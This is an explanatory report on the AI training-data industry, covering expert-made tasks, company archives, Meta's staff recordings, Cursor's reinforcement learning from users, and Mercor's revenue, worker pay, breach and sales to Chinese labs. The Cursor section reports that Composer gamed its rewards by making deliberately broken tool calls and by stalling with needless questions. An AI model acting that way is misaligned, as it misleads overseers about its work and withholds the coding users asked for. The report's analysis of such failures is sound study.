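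### A finished file and the decisions behind it

Cai, who writes about data markets, calls recorded work "Type 1" and manufactured work "Type 2". He also distinguishes a finished file from the decisions that led to it.

Suppose a company with sales of $10 million asks an analyst to forecast next year's sales. The analyst tries four versions:

| Assumption | Forecast | What the analyst decided |
|---|---|---|
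| Sales grow by 12%, the average of the past three years | $11.2 million | Rejected: one of those years included a large one-off order from a hospital |
| Sales grow by 4% and prices then rise by 5% | $10.92 million | Rejected: contracts fix the prices until the end of next year |
| Sales grow by 4% and a new customer spends $600,000 | $11 million | Rejected: the customer hasn't signed |
| Sales grow by 4% | $10.4 million | Kept |

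The finished spreadsheet contains only the last row. A model trained on it will learn that the analyst typed 4%, but not that the obvious figure was 12%, or that somebody had to find the hospital order to know 12% was wrong. The file's version history would show three higher forecasts being entered and then removed, without explanation. The point about fixed prices might be in a message from the sales director. The doubts about the new customer may not be written down anywhere, because everyone in the office knew the customer took months to sign anything.

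The submissions Wired described were recorded work, but mostly without the decisions behind it. An expert who invents a forecasting task, by contrast, can write down all three rejected assumptions and why each was rejected.

Cai thinks that manufactured work is fine for teaching a model the basics and that recorded work takes it "from twenty to eighty percent", but he didn't measure this. The closest thing to a test is Pan and colleagues' experiment, in which real files helped only slightly more than model-written ones. But their real files were finished documents from the web, so we can learn little from the result about the value of recorded decisions.

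Some buyers seem to pay more for records that include the decisions. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on China's AI data companies, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $420) for one record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan for a workplace record that includes the complete process. Buyers who pay the higher price hope a model will learn more from the extra detail, but they may be wrong about how much.

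Programmers record more of their reasons than most people do. Cai attributes AI's early success in coding partly to GitHub, where changes to code come with messages explaining them and tests that check them. But the reasons can still be missing from what a model is given. The developers agreed on the scikit-learn warning in SWE-bench, for example, in a discussion the model couldn't see.

Cai also claims that "everybody" in the industry sells manufactured work as recorded work. He gives no evidence, and he has a business interest in recorded work. Still, a buyer would have trouble checking, because an analyst working for a manager and a freelancer working for a data vendor could both produce the same tidy forecast with one growth rate.

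### Archives from closed companies

Old messages can supply some of the missing reasons, which helps explain why vendors want archives from Slack, a workplace chat service, and Jira, a task tracker. Cai told his audience that Mercor had probably approached some of them about buying their archives.

Companies that are closing down are more willing to sell. beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* quotes an April 2026 Forbes article about SimpleClosure, a firm that shuts down start-ups and sells their archives. The video-captioning company cielo24 sold 13 years of Slack messages, Jira tickets and emails. SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, described "a feeling of a gold rush" among AI companies looking for real-world data. According to TechSpot, Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on the kind of training infrastructure that uses such data.

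Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that an archive can sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but most sellers probably get much less. According to Futurism's *Whale Fall*, SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered just over $1 million for founders. That averages about $10,000 per deal, roughly the price of five of Mercor's legal training tasks.

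Archives may sell for little partly because they need a lot of work before a model can practise in them. Humanlaya, a Chinese data company, looks for bankrupt firms that had about 100 employees at their peak. The vendor then has to rebuild the links between the firm's tickets, messages and business records inside a simulated office. An archive also covers only what the staff did. If the analyst phoned the sales director and the model sends an email instead, the archive contains no reply, so a person or another model has to make one up.

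Futurism questions whether a model should be taught the habits of a failed company. That might be a problem if the model learns by imitating the employees. But a failed company can still have had an excellent bookkeeper, and a developer can use the archive as a setting for tasks without rewarding the model for repeating the company's decisions. A bad forecast could even be useful if the grader penalises the model for making the same mistake, though someone has to recognise the mistake first.

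Cai objects to dead companies for a different reason. They produce no new work, and old tasks lose their value as models learn to do them, so he would rather work with companies that are still operating. Huxiu makes a similar point about feedback. An engineer stationed at a working company can see whether a new system leads it to spend its budget better, but an archive can't show what would have happened if the company had used the system.

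According to Abdullahi, OpenAI considered buying data from closed businesses but dropped the idea because of concerns about removing all the personal information. SimpleClosure says it does remove all of it, and Yona said this was why parts of its sales platform were still in beta.

Removing names and addresses may not be enough to hide who wrote a message. A former colleague could probably tell who wrote "I'm back from surgery on Monday, can you take the Ohio account until then?" The founders get the money from the sale, but other people wrote most of the messages, and they had no reason at the time to expect that an AI developer would read them.

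### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026, Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that would record its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work-related apps and websites. It would also take occasional screenshots for context, according to Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Meta said the data was for training its models, which it described to employees as good at research and coding but still lacking some basic computer skills, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

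Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

A recording like this captures much of what a finished file leaves out. It would show the analyst opening the list of past orders, stopping at the hospital's and going back to change 12% to 4%. Anyone watching could guess the reason, although the recording doesn't show the analyst's thoughts. The reasons hardly matter for dropdown menus, because a program can check, without an expert's help, whether the right option is selected.

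The software also records whatever else is on the screen, and employees worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. Some thought they might be training their own replacements. At first, they couldn't opt out. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reports that by early June more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the programme, and Meta began to let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The petition later passed 1,800 signatures.

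The protests won those concessions, but Meta paused the programme only in June, after it had left sensitive data exposed (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*). According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), a Meta engineer had discovered that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations. Meta had promised not to use the data for any other purpose, but that promise gave employees little protection when so many people could open the files. Outside vendors also have to protect their data, and Mercor has had a breach too.

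As of mid-September, the programme was still suspended. Meta said taking part would be optional if it resumed. That would be fairer to the people being recorded, but a volunteer's screen would still show messages from colleagues who hadn't volunteered.

Meta hasn't said whether it ever trained a model on the recordings, so the case is good evidence of how staff react to being recorded but doesn't show how much a model learns from such recordings.

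### How Cursor learns from its users

The evidence about training on product use is better. Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, one of which, Tab, predicts what the programmer will do next. If the prediction is right, the programmer accepts it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a huge amount of feedback without paying anyone for it.

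Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward. Suppose Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only when the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

expected reward = 0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

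With a 40% chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns 0.15 on average, so it's worth making. With a 10% chance, it loses 0.15 on average, so the model does better by showing nothing. The 25% threshold follows from the rewards, so nobody has to give it to the model. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion, among other things.

Cursor announced the resulting model in September 2025. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same amount of use, programmers therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mostly learned to withhold suggestions that they would have rejected. If programmers had previously accepted 25 out of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept 25 out of 79, and the number rejected would fall from 75 to 54.

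In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulated environments work very well for training coding models, but that the user is the hardest part to simulate. Cursor therefore releases a version of Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust the weights, and releases the new version after checking it on Cursor's own tests. The cycle takes about five hours.

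The speed matters because this kind of reinforcement learning works best when the responses are to the version being trained. Responses to an older version may concern mistakes the model no longer makes. A company archive is even less suitable for this training, since it contains people's attempts and none of the model's.

Cursor tested the method by comparing versions of Composer 1.5 on real users:

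| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Delay before a response | −10.3% |

These improvements are modest, and Cursor doesn't give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. It also doesn't say how many five-hour cycles they took, which greatly affects how impressive they are. But the first measure is a good one because it reflects what happens after the user accepts an edit, including when a programmer changes their mind and deletes it an hour later. However, an edit can also survive because nobody has read it carefully.

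Composer found ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally threw out any example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the negative reward by making a broken call when it was likely to fail a task. In another case, it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Tab can also avoid a negative reward by staying quiet, but it was designed to do that when it's unsure, whereas an agent is supposed to write the code it was asked for.

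Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a simulation. This is probably right for edits that break a program straight away. But rewards from users weren't enough to stop Composer's excessive questions, which Cursor caught by monitoring how often the model edited code. Users are also unlikely to punish a security hole that nobody will discover for a year.

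Developers can learn much less from clicks and deleted edits about whether advice on a lease or a rash was correct. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports from leaked internal documents that OpenAI also has people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information. Other companies may sell their records. The founder of a profitable AI app told Huxiu that a friend at DeepSeek had advised him to give up on the product and sell the data instead. This might make business sense, but the users who produced the data had signed up to use an app, not to supply data for sale.

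### Where outcomes are enough and where experts are needed

Permission to use the files has to come from whoever owns them and, for private messages, ideally from the people who wrote them. Experts can't give this permission, but they can sometimes make it unnecessary. Mercor's lawyers do this by inventing a company instead of using a client's files, which loses some realism but avoids most of the legal risk that Brown described.

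A recorded outcome can often replace an expert's judgement if it arrives quickly and the task is common. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, and it suggests so many that lucky and unlucky results average out. The sales forecast is much harder to judge this way. Suppose the slow customer signs after all and the year's sales come to $11 million. A grader that looked only at the outcome would score the forecast that included the unsigned contract above the analyst's forecast of $10.4 million. The company makes one such forecast a year, so the luck would take decades to average out. An expert can say today that the analyst was right to leave the customer out.

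Cai also looks for results that come from an independent party, such as a customer's payment or a court's decision. An analyst who reports on their own forecast has a reason to overstate its success.

Outcomes are less useful for explaining why a decision was made. If sales did come to $10.4 million, that wouldn't show why the analyst had rejected 12%. According to Huxiu, vendors bring in experts to fill this gap with rubrics, some of which have more than a hundred criteria. The best person to ask is whoever did the work. OpenAI could ask its contractors, but the buyer of a defunct company's archive usually has to rely on an outsider's reconstruction. This may not matter much for training, because the reason has to be a good one but doesn't have to be the one the analyst had at the time.

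Whether recorded work covers rare cases depends on how much of it there is. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so a one-in-a-million situation comes up about 400 times a day. The archive of a company with 100 employees might contain one lawsuit and no tax inspections, so anyone who wants to train a model to handle an inspection will have to write an example.

Even a large archive can be misleading about a rare danger. Anna, the client in Surge's tax test, would lose a tax break worth up to $37,500 if she waited too long to sell her condo. Suppose one client in 50 does this. If an adviser never mentions the deadline, the omission will do no harm in 49 of every 50 files, and rewarding a model for those outcomes would do little to teach it to include the warning. Yet the omission would cost clients an average of up to $750 each. A tax professional can tell that the warning belongs in the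 advice without reviewing 50 files.

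## The market for expert-made training tasks: Mercor and its competitors

Data vendors sell judgement like the tax professional's. They rarely publish their prices or what share goes to the professional, but in July 2026 reporters obtained Mercor's accounts.

### Mercor's accounts

The Information reported, citing Mercor's financial documents, that the company had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from AI model developers. Mercor has told potential investors that its biggest customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

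"Gross" revenue is everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its experts. According to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, about two-thirds goes to the experts. That would be about $410 million of the $614 million, leaving about $205 million. Mercor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work) was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) gives the same figures for the experts' share and the latest margin, but it also relies on The Information, so it isn't independent confirmation.

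Foody usually quotes annualised revenue, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. By that measure Mercor passed $2 billion in June, or about $167 million for the month. Revenue averaged $102 million a month over the half-year, so annualising June gives a much higher figure than annualising that average would. Growth seems to have continued. Sacra, which estimates the revenue of private companies, puts the annualised figure at $3 billion by the end of October.

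On 10 November, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Both Foody and Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, give these numbers. Some of the money went to employees who sold their shares, but Mercor hasn't said how much. The valuation is ten times June's annualised revenue, and about 30 times what remains after Mercor pays its contractors.

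Nvidia is one of the investors and also pays Mercor to help develop its open models, according to The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Funding Its AI Data Supplier Mercor*. Because Nvidia adds to both Mercor's revenue and its valuation, neither is fully independent evidence of demand.

### Surge, Scale, Handshake and the labs' own teams

Surge was the bigger company until recently. It has been profitable since it launched and reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, compared with $870 million at Scale AI, according to *Feeding the machine*. Its founder, Edwin Chen, had bought data at Google, Twitter and Facebook and thought the vendors were "body shops" that made up for poor quality with quantity. Surge recruits more selectively through a platform called Data Annotation Tech, which paid around $30 an hour. Workers in California are suing Surge and Scale over unpaid wages and for treating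 them as contractors instead of employees. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that investors valued Surge at $25 billion in 2025.

Scale ran into difficulty after Meta bought a stake in it. Meta's rivals feared that their plans would leak, so Google planned to stop using Scale, according to a Reuters report cited in Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*. A vendor knows which abilities each customer is trying to improve, often months before the customer releases a model. Buteau concludes that neutrality is now part of what a vendor sells.

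Handshake started as a job site for students and recent graduates. In August 2025 it had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each posting attracted 26% more applications. The weak job market hurts Handshake's original business, but it also gives the company plenty of people to offer AI developers.

The labs can also do the work themselves. A founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A lab with its own team avoids the vendor's margin, keeps its priorities secret, and may know more than any vendor about subjects such as AI research. At Mercor's 33% margin, it could save at most a third of the price, but it would have to find, check and manage the experts itself. Vendors are particularly useful when a lab suddenly needs two hundred accountants because, as another founder noted, they have the people.

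### What a task costs

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the usual price of a task at between $200 and $2,000. In rare cases, a very complicated software task can cost $20,000. The simulated software costs extra, about $20,000 for a basic copy of a website and perhaps $300,000 for a good copy of Slack. The Slack copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task if it is used for 300 tasks, but only $100 if it is used for 3,000, so it makes sense to write many tasks for the same environment.

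In the Sequoia Capital talk, Foody gave an example of Mercor's pricing. A task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500, so Mercor would have to charge about $2,240 to earn a 33% margin.

The price also depends on who else can use the task. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. If the exclusive price is $2,240, a lab that doesn't mind sharing might therefore pay about $500:

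| How the vendor sells the task | Revenue | Left after paying the expert $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| To one lab exclusively | $2,240 | $740 |
| To one lab at the shared price | $500 | −$1,000 |
| To three labs at the shared price | $1,500 | $0 |
| To five labs at the shared price | $2,500 | $1,000 |
| To ten labs at the shared price | $5,000 | $3,500 |

The expert gets $1,500 in every row. Selling the same task repeatedly can be very profitable, but the vendor has to pay for it before knowing whether enough labs will buy it. Foody says Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars building data to sell this way, mostly to newer labs.

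For a large lab, the price of a task may matter less than its quality. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a $200 task costs $2,600 in total and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. If half of the cheap tasks and nine in ten of the expensive ones are sound, the lab pays $5,200 for each sound cheap task and about $4,900 for each sound expensive one. Faulty tasks can also teach the model to cheat, which makes the cheap ones even worse value.

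Mechanize has an interest in this argument, and it doesn't hold for everyone. When Applied Compute trained GLM 4.7 on Mercor's tasks, computing cost about $280 per task. At that rate, and with the same shares of sound tasks, cheap tasks would cost $960 per sound task and expensive tasks about $2,500. A small company might reasonably buy cheap tasks and throw out the bad ones.

Tests are expensive too. Heiner bases his $15 million estimate for a coding test on engineers who earn $500,000 a year, or $250 an hour over 2,000 hours:

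1,000 tasks × 60 hours × $250 = $15 million

Each task costs $15,000, well above Mercor's top price of $10,000. Heiner also assumes that a third of the tasks need replacing every year as models learn to do them, which adds $5 million a year. A third may be too low, since the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months.

Each cheaper way to make a test has a drawback. Public code may already be in a model's training data, tasks written with a model's help tend to share its blind spots, and lower-paid workers may not know enough to write hard tasks. A test with 100 tasks instead of 1,000 would cost only $1.5 million, but the standard error of a score near 50% would rise from 1.6 points to 5, which is too large to distinguish models with similar scores.

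### Does anyone buy 50,000 tasks a month?

Foody told his audience that "certain frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month from us". He had just given $2,000 as an example price per task. At that price, one lab would spend $100 million a month, or 60% of Mercor's June revenue, and two would spend more than Mercor's total revenue for that month.

According to Foody, the experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, or about 830,000 a month. Writing 50,000 tasks at ten hours each would take 500,000 hours, again 60% of the monthly total. The labs' budgets are a further problem. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments over the next year. That is a little over $83 million a month for all its suppliers, although the budget may have grown since then.

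The claim would be much easier to believe if the tasks were smaller. At $500 and two and a half hours each, 50,000 tasks would cost $25 million and take 125,000 hours. Ready-made tasks would need no new work. Foody also said "might", so he may have been describing an order that Mercor could handle, not one it regularly receives. Multiplying his two numbers would therefore not give a reliable figure for Mercor's sales to one lab.

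### Why quality is hard to buy

Finding experts is easier than getting good tasks from them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding the experts "isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. Another said the only limit on the company's revenue was the difficulty of producing enough tasks at the required quality.

Part of the problem is timing. Labs often want only tasks that current models fail, and experts may need weeks or months to write them. Suppose a lab orders 1,000 legal tasks at $2,000 each and releases a better model before they arrive. If the new model passes 400 of them more than 70% of the time, the lab may drop those 400, on which it spent $800,000, even though the vendor did nothing wrong and the tasks would have been useful before the new model's release.

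A lab also can't see most faults when the tasks arrive. A weak grader may look fine until a model has attempted the task many times and found the flaw. The best check is to train one copy of a model with the new tasks and another without them, then compare the two on held-out tasks. But by Mechanize's estimate, training on 1,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million in computing. With 480 held-out tasks and a pass rate of around 40%, the standard error of the difference would be about three percentage points, so a lab would struggle to tell a vendor whose data adds two points from one whose data adds nothing.

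This is one reason for a lab to use several vendors. OpenAI, for example, has bought from Scale, Handshake and Mercor. Spreading orders lets a lab compare suppliers and protects it if one of them fails. But if everyone's tasks go into the same training run, it becomes even harder to tell whose data helped, and a lab can easily drop a vendor that can't show a gain. Palazzolo writes in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders* that even the big vendors aren't "absolutely crucial", and their customers have reduced spending on them from time to time.

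Contractors can also use a chatbot to do part of the work that the lab is paying an expert to do. A lab researcher asked Barber and Denain how anyone could be sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". Data vendors forbid this, and their staff describe a constant struggle to filter out machine-written work. A buyer who wants model-written tasks can get them much more cheaply, as Xiaomi did.

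Buyers in China seem to have similar trouble, judging by CMLKevin and Sun's complaint that local environments are unreliable. Cai claims that vendors sell manufactured work as recorded work, which would be another form of dilution if true.

Vendors make dilution more likely when they cut the time experts get for a task. *You Could Be Next*, a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, also available in Chinese, describes a retail specialist whose time limit fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. According to Huxiu, she turned off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to change her task so that the two chatbots would fail it. She then had another chatbot check whether the result sounded machine-written.

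### What the experts earn

Mercor's average pay is probably quite high. Revenue was growing, so more than half of the $614 million must have come in the second quarter. Sacra's estimate for the end of 2025 implies first-quarter revenue of at least $190 million, which leaves at most $424 million for the second. If contractors received two-thirds of second-quarter revenue, they earned between $205 million and $283 million for 2.5 million hours, or roughly $80 to $115 an hour. The true average would be lower if Foody's count leaves out less specialised workers.

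The average covers a wide range of pay. A few specialists in the industry earn $1,000 an hour. At the low end, Mercor ended a project called Musen, which had employed about 5,000 people at $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16, according to AI Productivity. Mercor said the new project would have a steadier supply of tasks and let people work more hours.

Most people also can't get full-time hours. Foody writes that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but the company told The Verge's reporter that about 30,000 worked on its platform each week. If that was still true in the second quarter, each of them averaged a little over six hours a week. Most of the five million must be people who signed up and are still waiting for work or have given up.

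### Cancelled projects and monitored hours

The Verge's reporter interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom used false names because they feared retaliation. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes the opening of the Verge article, in which a former content marketer called Katya answers an ad for copywriting at $45 an hour. AI had already automated much of her old job.

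Katya's first project with Mercor involved writing ideal answers and rubrics. She liked it and was counting on the money for a deposit on a flat. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour in advance, and hundreds of people rushed to finish them before they ran out. A later project was much like the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she now had to write questions that the AI model would fail. Almost everyone the reporter interviewed about Mercor said that as a project went on, the requirements got harder, the time got shorter and the pay fell.

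Another worker, Chris, wrote for an unscripted television show until its producers replaced much of his work with ChatGPT. At Mercor, a program called Insightful tracked his working time to the second and recorded what he did on his computer. If it marked any of that time as unproductive, Mercor could deduct it from his pay. Colleagues who said a task had taken too long sometimes disappeared from the project the next day. Chris began turning the timer off while he read the instructions and whenever he ran over the time limit, to look faster.

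Unrecorded work can cut a good hourly rate by more than half. Someone on $45 an hour who spends eight hours on a task but records three and a half earns less than $20 an hour. It also misleads the vendor into thinking that three and a half hours was enough. The companies say they need monitoring to record hours accurately and catch people using AI. Some workers do use AI, but the retail specialist did so because of the time limit, and she got around the monitoring by turning it off.

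The insecurity extends beyond Mercor. A screenwriter named Fowler, whose essay Longreads recommends, was hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Sometimes the software vanished from her screen while she was working. Mercor told her it tries to give people "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

Many of the workers think they are training their replacements. "I joked with my friends I'm training AI to take my job someday," Katie Williams, a video editor who worked for Mercor, told the Wall Street Journal in a remark that Futurism repeated. An Emmy-winning documentary maker told a colleague that it felt like being handed a shovel to dig your own grave.

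They are right about what the data is for, since Foody himself says the labs want to automate everything people do on a laptop. But Katya and Chris had lost their work to AI before they began training it, and one expert who refuses makes little difference when thousands of others are waiting. Advisor Perspectives describes professional training of AI as the one clear example so far of new work that AI has created, but for Katya and Chris it was a less secure version of the work they had lost.

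### The March breach

Mercor uses an AI interviewer to interview applicants on camera, and requires those it hires to pass a background check. The company therefore holds recordings of their faces and voices, along with their identity details and its customers' training data.

In March 2026, hackers broke into Mercor through a supply-chain attack on third-party software it used, reportedly an open-source package called LiteLLM. They may have taken up to four terabytes of data. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said the leak had made an "incredible amount of state-of-the-art training data now available to China", according to TBPN Digest (2026). The digest also warned that criminals could combine the interview videos with personal details to make deepfakes.

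Meta suspended its work with Mercor and hadn't resumed it by late July. Dina (2026) writes in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that the breach cost Mercor this customer. Annualised revenue still passed $2 billion three months later, so the effect on the whole business was small. This suggests that the remaining customers had no equally good supplier ready or thought another vendor would be no safer.

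The workers' loss may last longer than the labs'. Stolen training tasks become less valuable as models improve, and labs can order new ones, but workers can't change their faces. Some of those affected have joined class-action lawsuits, although many others may depend on Mercor for their next project.

### Selling to Chinese developers

After the breach, ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argued that expert-made data is central to America's lead in AI. Yet Chinese developers can buy a good deal of it legally. In August 2026, Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies. That figure is uncertain because it comes from two entrepreneurs in the business, who said they got it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers data labelling in general and doesn't show how much was spent on environments.

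In November, ChinaTalk connected nine American companies, including Mercor, Surge, Turing and AfterQuery, with work for Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* stresses that the evidence varied and didn't show that all nine had sold environments. ChinaTalk had seen data indicating that Mercor sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba.

Chinese labs supplied only about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter, according to Roko's Basilisk, a newsletter that summarises the Forbes report. That would be between $6 million and $8.5 million for the quarter. AfterQuery earned at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about a tenth of the reported market. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese developers, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

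If Chinese vendors' environments are as unreliable as CMLKevin and Sun say, it makes sense for the labs to buy American ones. Forbes also reported that ready-made data may save them time testing different ways to train. The research firm SemiAnalysis believes that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these did a lot to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM 4.6. If so, GLM 4.6 may have been trained in Surge's environments before Surge used it for the CoreCraft experiment. The gain from CoreCraft would still be real, but a model without that earlier training might have gained more or less.

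The argument became public in early December, when the founders of Scale and Micro1, another data vendor, criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Foody confirmed the sales but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue. He denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. The drop from 2% doesn't necessarily mean that Mercor sold less to Chinese customers, because its total revenue had grown a lot since the spring.

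The critics' companies compete with Mercor, and their complaint could refer to several practices. Selling a Chinese lab the exclusive tasks that OpenAI had paid for would betray OpenAI, but selling it ready-made tasks that any lab can buy would not, though some may object on political grounds. It is harder to judge a vendor that builds an environment for one customer and then adapts it for another, which ChinaTalk says vendors may do. Foody says separate teams work for Mercor's most important customers and that those customers own the results, but outsiders can't check how separate the datasets are.

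The subject matter of the training tasks may be more important than the total spent. Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. Training tasks for finance seem harmless, but a good cybersecurity environment could teach a model to attack as well as defend. ChinaTalk raised this risk but didn't establish that any of the reported sales covered cybersecurity or biology. A ban on sales would probably slow Chinese labs but not stop them, since Xiaomi has already shown that a developer can make considerable progress with environments that models built.

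### Will the demand last?

Developers mostly don't train agents on work that takes more than ten hours, but Foody thinks they will soon need tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1,000-hour task would cost $150,000 if an expert had to do all the work, so $1 billion would buy fewer than 7,000 of them. Vendors' revenue could therefore keep growing even if labs bought far fewer tasks. The labs could probably afford this. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

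Mercor also hopes to sell to ordinary companies. In Riley's report, the company's other chief executive, Adarsh Hiremath, says that good results on public tests don't show whether a model can cope with "the systems, policies and edge cases" of a particular business. A better general model wouldn't automatically know these, just as it wouldn't automatically know whether a bank prefers the mean or the median. While raising money, Mercor forecast that AI start-ups and large companies would bring in more of its revenue than model developers by 2028. Start-ups and large companies brought in at most $55 million in the first half of 2026, compared with about $559 million from model developers, so their spending would have to grow tenfold even if the developers' spending didn't grow.

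The market could decline because the handful of model developers that provide nearly all of Mercor's revenue are also the companies best able to hire their own experts or have models write the tasks. Mercor itself says it spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which don't include contractors' pay.

Experts can also run out of things to teach. Josh Dzieza, who has reported on data workers for years, argues in a passage quoted by Longreads that their number may keep rising, but that each job will last only until machines can imitate it. Few experts can simply move to another field when that happens, because expertise takes years to develop.

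Mercor's forecasts imply that experts will get a smaller share of its revenue. It expects its gross margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would leave at most 44% of revenue for contractors in 2030, down from about two-thirds. At June's annualised revenue of $2 billion, a two-thirds share would be about $1.3 billion a year. If the share fell to 44%, Mercor would need revenue of about $3 billion to pay contractors the same total. If Sacra's estimate for October is right, Mercor's revenue has already reached that level, so experts as a group could earn more even as their share shrinks. But that total could go to different people every year, and a growing part of it could go to a few specialists on very long tasks.
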